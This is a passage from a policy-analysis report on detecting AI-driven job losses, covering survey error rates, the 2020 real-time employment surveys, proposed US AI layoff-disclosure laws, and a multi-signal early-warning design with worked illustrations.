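A biased survey of job loss can still track change if its error rates stay the same. As before, $p$ is the true share of people who lost a job to AI, $s$ is the chance that one of them reports it, and $f$ is the chance that anyone else reports it falsely. If $s$ and $f$ don't change, the reported share $r$ moves by

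$$\Delta r = (s - f)\,\Delta p$$

If only $f$ changes, the reported share changes by $(1-p)\,\Delta f$, even though no one's job has changed. The table shows both cases and a third, in which employers become more open about AI's role.

| What happens | True share ($p$) | True cases reported ($s$) | False reports ($f$) | Reported share ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 2% | 3.0% |
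| More people lose jobs to AI | 4% | 50% | 2% | 3.9% |
| News coverage leads more people to blame AI | 2% | 50% | 3% | 3.9% |
| Employers tell more people that AI was the reason | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% |

In the second row, the true share rises by two points and the reported share by 0.96. A researcher who knew $s$ and $f$ could divide 0.96 by 0.48 to recover the two points exactly. The third row gives almost the same survey result with no extra job loss, which would be a false alarm. No sample would be large enough to distinguish the two cases.

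Raising $f$ by one point adds 0.98 points to the reported share, while raising $s$ by one point adds only 0.02. Growing worry about AI could easily raise $f$.

Estimates of AI adoption are much less vulnerable to false reports because adoption is common. If 40% of workers use AI, a one-point rise in the share of non-users who falsely report using it adds only 0.6 points to measured adoption. Bick and colleagues measured growth of nearly 10 points in a year.

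Even stable errors make a survey less sensitive. If everyone answered correctly, a survey would need about 1,100 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AI job loss from 2% to 4%. With the error rates in the first two rows, it would need about 5,700.

### The test of spring 2020

The pandemic is a good test of speed because US employment collapsed within weeks when much of the economy closed in March 2020. Web searches for unemployment-related terms responded first, rising by more than 200% in the five days from 14 March, according to the Chicago Fed. On 26 March, the Department of Labor reported 3.3 million unemployment claims for the previous week, more than ten times the number a week earlier. By 15 April, *Tracking Labor Market Developments during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2020) had presented a weekly employment series based on ADP's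 payroll data.

The official household survey was much slower. Its March round covered 8 to 14 March, before most of the closures, and put the unemployment rate at about 4.5%. The April results, which put it at 14.7%, came out only on 8 May.

Bick and Blandin had started the Real-Time Population Survey to fill this gap. Collecting 2,000 responses took two or three days, and they published results for mid-April on 24 April, two weeks before the official ones. VoxEU's *Real-time labour market estimates during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak* (2020) reports their estimate that 55.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 were employed, down from 72.7% in mid-March. The official figure was 62.7%. The survey correctly showed an enormous fall in employment, but it showed a fall of 17 points instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval for its April estimate, from 53.9% to 57.8%, didn't include the official figure.

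The official figure was also too high. BLS estimated that the survey had wrongly counted up to 7.5 million people as employed but absent from work. Correcting for that would lower April employment to about 59%, still above the real-time estimate.

Unemployment claims did better. Americans filed about 24 million between 15 March and 18 April. The official figures implied that employment fell by about 20 million, or 27 million after the correction, while the real-time survey implied 34 million. At the time, Bick and Blandin thought claims probably understated the losses, partly because state agencies were overwhelmed and some people didn't know they qualified.

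Bick and Blandin (2020), in *The Labor Market Impact of a Pandemic*, later compared the two surveys' employment rates for adults aged 18 to 64 month by month.

| | April | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official survey | 62.7% | 64.7% | 67.0% | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 61.9% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
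| Gap in points | 0.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The 61.9% for April is much closer to the official figure than the 55.8% published in real time, but it appeared months after the official figure. The 55.8% is therefore the better guide to how such a survey would perform in the next emergency.

From June to October, the gap between the two surveys stayed at about two points and they showed similar rises of 3.6 and 3.2 points, which is consistent with a stable bias. But in May, the real-time survey showed employment still falling when the official one already showed a recovery, so its bias was least stable when speed mattered most.

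Random recruitment didn't guarantee accuracy either. Bick and Blandin compared surveys on the simpler question of whether people had worked in the previous week. Their opt-in survey differed from the official one by 2.3 percentage points on average, while the Understanding America Study, which recruits its panel at random, differed by 5.1.

### Why AI is harder to detect

In 2020, about 20 million people stopped working in a month, so even a survey that was seven points off gave a useful warning. If AI removed two million jobs over two years, the loss would average about 83,000 a month, below the employer survey's detection threshold. Employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September 2026. Subtracting 83,000 would leave a loss of 35,000 a month, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary weak month like November.

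The cause of the 2020 collapse was also obvious, so nobody needed a survey to identify it. The official household survey sorts unemployed people by how they became unemployed. In October 2026, about 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 0.8 million had left a job, 2.3 million were returning to the labour force and 0.8 million were looking for their first job. None of these categories shows whether AI, weak sales or a new manager was responsible. Unemployment claims don't show the cause either, though they were the best early signal in 2020.

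Unemployment claims would also miss an employer that stops hiring. The closest official monthly count of those affected is the number of people looking for a first job, which was 702,000 in August, 818,000 in September and 778,000 in October. Changes of that size are well within the survey's normal error. The count also leaves out graduates who have given up looking and those who have taken a job in a shop.

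## Which combination of sources would give early warning?

The most promising mix combines job advertisements, payroll counts by occupation, unemployment claims, and a monthly survey that re-interviews the same workers. It would raise an alarm only when two different kinds of evidence agree. In the illustration below, the alarm comes about ten weeks after an occupation starts to shrink, when roughly two-fifths of the jobs that will disappear have gone. Nobody seems to run such a system yet, although most of the parts exist.

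### What is running now

The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, in which a wording change made AI use seem to jump in 2025, also asks whether AI is increasing or decreasing a business's employment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* notes that researchers can link the Bureau's surveys to the same businesses' employment over time, so they could check whether firms that say AI is reducing their headcount actually shrank.

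The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) plans to add AI questions to its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the module still needed clearance from the White House budget office. Respondents account for all 24 hours of one recent day, which should make the survey a good check on what other surveys find about AI use, but it isn't designed to count job losses.

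The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate is the obvious place for regular questions about AI. In the 2026 federal budget, Congress told BLS to track AI's effects on the economy, including job loss, and nine senators followed up with a letter. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, includes three draft monthly questions on whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provides it. It also includes a longer draft annual supplement. The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give BLS 18 months after enactment to start collecting statistics on AI use. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, collection might not begin until mid-2028.

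Private projects are faster. Epoch AI has run a monthly poll since October and lets anyone download the answers, and the Budget Lab at Yale regularly checks whether the mix of occupations is shifting. Anthropic and other AI companies publish summaries of their usage logs, but each company decides what to release, when, and how to define it. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that the Labor Department broker common standards for anonymised data from AI developers and payroll firms. That would help, as long as companies couldn't stop publishing when the figures made them look bad.

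Eurostat already surveys firms about AI in 32 countries, and Denmark has shown that a statistics office can link workers' answers to their tax records. But the Danish study appeared more than a year after the last records it used, so a warning system would have to work much faster.

### Making employers report

Several laws and bills would make employers disclose job cuts caused by AI. The best known is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025. A House version followed in June 2026, and neither had become law by early December.

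| Law or bill | Status | Who reports | How often | Covers unfilled posts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Act (federal) | Introduced | Listed companies and federal agencies; others if regulators add them | Quarterly | Yes |
| SB 951 (California) | Signed 30 September 2026 | Employers ordering a mass layoff, relocation or closure | With each notice | No |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Passed; unsigned on 27 August 2026 | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Yearly | Yes |

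The strongest reason to use these measures is that they could count unfilled posts, which workers can't report and unemployment claims don't include. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would have companies count layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining that are "substantially due" to AI. Companies would report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and BLS would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter. A layoff in early January might not appear in the public figures until the end of May. Companies would give industry codes, not occupations, so a fall in customer service jobs would be spread across banking, retail and insurance.

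The bill also has a loophole that could let a company avoid headlines by waiting to give up a vacant post. It counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it during the previous quarter. If a representative leaves in January and the company formally gives up the post in July, the post was empty throughout the previous quarter, so it isn't counted.

California's law comes closer to giving researchers the data they need on occupations. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), a notice must give the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, the occupations and locations, and the tasks that AI will take over. But this requirement applies only when an employer already has to give notice, which for layoffs means dismissing at least 50 people within 30 days. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts also required employers to report when they permanently stopped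 hiring for an occupation because of AI, or face a fine of $500 a day. Legislators replaced that requirement with a study due by January 2028. Giella gives July 2027 as the law's start date, but the signed text sets no date, and most California laws take effect the January after signing.

New York's bill would cover unfilled posts and reduced hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An annual report is useful for studying what happened, but too slow to give early warning.

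The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimated that an April draft of the bill would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that, which seems modest. Those figures leave out what employers would spend on deciding which cuts AI caused. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses whether anyone can make that judgement reliably. The record so far is poor, since the employers who cited AI for about a fifth of announced cuts never ticked the box for it on New York's layoff notices. Reporting duties are still worth having as a record of what employers say, but a warning system shouldn't treat their explanations as measurements.

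### The competing proposals

Many experts think current data are inadequate but disagree about whom to ask. In *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, Kertai (2026), writing for the technology-policy think tank ITIF, opposes new reporting duties on businesses and wants statistical agencies to expand existing surveys and pair employer surveys with worker surveys. Employees often start using public AI tools before their company adopts any, so employers' answers alone would understate adoption. Employers can say whether AI is a pilot in one department or part of daily operations everywhere.

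The pairing is right because each side can report things the other can't see. But Kertai's proposal is for understanding how AI changes work, and more detailed surveys alone would not show a sudden fall in hiring.

Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, recommended a more direct remedy to a Senate panel, which was to link businesses' answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Palagashvili also recommended adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, a change the Foundation for American Innovation supports too. The foundation opposes the senators' idea of adding occupations to the official survey of job openings instead, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month. Spread over about 800 occupations, that would be around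 ten businesses each.

Official figures by occupation are too slow at present to give early warning. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that each estimate in the main BLS series uses three years of data, so analysts can measure change only over three-year periods. Wage records that included occupations would be a large improvement, but employers file them quarterly, so they would be better for confirming a job loss than for warning of one.

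Other proposals would pool data. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, collect data that companies choose to share and track moves between jobs for at least 15 occupations. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) describes a similar partnership that BLS would run, proposed in December by a task force backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Voluntary sharing avoids most of the cost and privacy objections, but the companies cutting the most jobs could decline to take part.

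### A mix built from the evidence

Each source should do the job it is good at.

| What to watch | Sources | Why these |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Worker survey, with usage logs as a supplement | Workers know who does the work now |
| Demand for workers | Job advertisements and hiring on payrolls | Cuts through unfilled posts appear here first |
| Losses | Payroll counts and unemployment claims | They don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI |
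| Accuracy of the answers | Survey answers linked to wage records | They show how many reported job losses are real |

The survey needs the most new work. It should interview the same people every month, and keep interviewing them after they leave a job. It would need 10,000 people to cover 500 workers in each of the 20 most exposed occupations. At the normal rate of moves into unemployment, it would find around 110 new job losers a month. In six months it would find about as many as Gallup did by interviewing 23,000 people. The interviews would cost about $660,000 a year at the $5.50 a response that Bick and colleagues paid on an opt-in panel. Random recruitment would cost more.

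In the first interview, respondents should tick the tasks they do on a list for their occupation. In every later interview, interviewers should go back to the same list and ask who does each task now: the respondent, the respondent with AI's help, a colleague, a machine, or nobody. A task that a chatbot takes over completely would then stay on the list, unlike in Epoch AI's July survey. Asking who does the task also avoids suggesting AI as the answer.

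The Foundation for American Innovation's draft would miss such cases. It asks only people who use generative AI at work about replaced tasks, as Epoch AI did in March. It also asks how many extra hours people would need without AI, a comparison that METR's programmers got very wrong, instead of asking how long a recent task took. Its question about whether the immediate team has grown or shrunk is good because people notice when colleagues leave, but it should go to everyone and shouldn't mention AI.

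Questions about AI use should cover the past seven days, and questions about job changes should cover the time since the last interview. The wording should stay fixed, and if a change is unavoidable, a random half of the sample should get the new wording first. Monthly interviews may also make people notice AI more because they keep being asked about it. Replacing part of the panel each month and comparing newcomers' answers with everyone else's would measure this effect.

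A survey of workers would still miss people who never got a first job. BLS will begin following a new cohort of young Americans in 2027, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants that survey to include questions about AI from the start. Early warning would need faster data, such as a monthly survey of recent graduates and school-leavers that records their applications, interviews and offers.

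Finally, researchers should ask respondents for permission to link their survey answers to wage records. If 100 people report losing a job and the records show that 90 of them left their employer, researchers learn how far to trust the other answers. Some people may refuse, and they may differ from those who agree.

### An illustration: a 10% fall in six months

Suppose an occupation has 2.7 million workers, about as many as customer service has representatives. In a normal month, 72,000 leave and employers hire 72,000 replacements. From January, chatbots take over much of the work, and each month employers hire only 36,000 people and dismiss an extra 9,000. Employment falls by 45,000 a month, or 10% by the end of June, and four-fifths of the fall comes from employers not replacing people who leave.

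Suppose the warning system has three signals, each compared with the same signal in similar occupations that AI affects less. The thresholds are invented, and real ones would need testing on past data.

| Signal | Switches on when |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The share of workers who say AI now does one of their tasks rises by 5 points within three months |
| Demand | Advertisements are down by at least 15% for two months running |
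| Losses | Payroll employment falls by 3% within three months, or unemployment claims rise by 25% |

An alarm requires a signal from at least two of the three sources. The next table is based on an assumed 30% fall in job advertisements, which is smaller than the fall in hiring because employers still recruit each other's staff.

| | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
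| Fall in employment since December | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10% |
| Fall in advertisements | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Say AI does one of their tasks (20% in December) | 22% | 26% | 30% | 33% | 35% | 36% |
| Extra unemployment claims | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 |

By early February, analysts would see only one bad month for advertisements, which isn't enough to trigger the demand signal. The February figures arrive in early March and trigger it. In mid-March, the February survey shows a rise of six points. With 500 respondents, the survey would have only about a two-in-three chance of crossing its threshold, but the February payroll count arrives at about the same time and crosses its own threshold, assuming payroll firms could publish figures by occupation as quickly as ADP publishes its weekly total. The alarm goes off in mid-March, with about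 110,000 jobs gone and 160,000 still to be lost.

The survey is useful here mainly for explaining the other two signals, and it barely speeds up the warning. Offshoring or a drop in customer demand could also cut both job advertisements and payrolls. If workers report that AI has taken over their tasks, AI becomes a much more likely cause.

Unemployment claims hardly help. If 58% of the dismissed workers file, as in the Californian study of six large employers, they would add about 5,200 claims a month nationwide. California has roughly a ninth of American jobs, so its share would be about 580, or 1% of the claims it receives each month from highly exposed occupations, which is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation.

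Existing public sources would do worse. The official household survey would contain about 650 of these workers in December and 585 in June, a drop that could just about be due to chance, and the June figures would come out in July. Epoch AI's tracker would include about 22 of them a month. Under the Clarity Act, the first quarterly figures would come out by the end of May, when employment would already be down by 8%. California would receive few layoff notices, because employers who don't replace workers who leave aren't laying anyone off.

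The illustration deliberately uses an occupation where job loss is hard to detect, because so many people leave it voluntarily. BLS expects about 24,000 customer service representatives to leave the occupation each month. If employers replaced none of them for six months, employment would fall by only about 5%. A 10% fall in that time would therefore require at least 120,000 dismissals, unless more people than usual quit, and claims would rise much more. Very fast job loss would be easier to detect in an occupation with low turnover.

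### The same rule when only the news changes

Now suppose that hiring and employment in the same occupation stay normal, but several large companies blame AI for layoffs. Something like those layoffs happened in late 2026. Going by the November total of more than 75,000 that Giella reports, announced cuts that employers attributed to AI rose about sixfold in three months, to around 21,000.

Workers would hear the news too. The share who say they lost a job to AI might rise from 3% to 3.9% with no extra job loss, as in the earlier example of false reports. Some might also start to describe old software as AI, so the task signal could switch on by mistake. Advertisements, payrolls and claims would stay flat, so only one signal would be on and the alarm would not go off.

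A warning rule that counted employers' and workers' explanations as two separate signals would have triggered immediately. Workers may be repeating what their employer told them, so neither explanation should count towards a warning.

The rule can still fail. If the company that collects job advertisements changed its method in the same months, the number of advertisements might drop by 15% and produce a second false signal. Waiting for the payroll figures would catch this error but would delay any announcement by a few weeks.

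### Missed disruptions and false alarms

Requiring more signals before issuing a warning reduces false alarms but misses more real disruptions. Suppose the system watches 20 occupations every month, and each signal has a 2.5% chance of switching on by accident and an 80% chance of detecting a real disruption in time.

| Signals required | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a real disruption |
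|---|---|---|
| One of three | About 18 | 99% |
| Two of three | About 0.4 | 90% |
| All three | Almost none | 51% |

Two looks like the best choice, but false alarms would be more common than the one every two years shown in the table. That figure is calculated as if the signals' errors were unrelated, and a slump in one industry would move job advertisements and payrolls together.

Missed disruptions and false alarms harm different people. If the system misses a disruption, the harm falls on dismissed workers and people looking for a first job, most of whom don't know that many others are in the same position. If it raises a false alarm, taxpayers fund retraining that nobody needed, some workers leave an occupation that was still hiring, and people may ignore the next warning. GovAI describes a similar trade-off between wasting resources on an overreaction and leaving workers without support.

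Governments can match their response to the strength of the evidence. One signal could prompt extra interviews in the occupation, which cost little. Two signals could prompt job-search help and a public notice. Larger spending could wait until payroll data or unemployment claims confirm the losses.

Some proposals would trigger help much later than that. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in October, that would extend the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. The rate was a little over 4% in October, so about seven million more people would have to be out of work first. If all 270,000 people in the illustration became unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.
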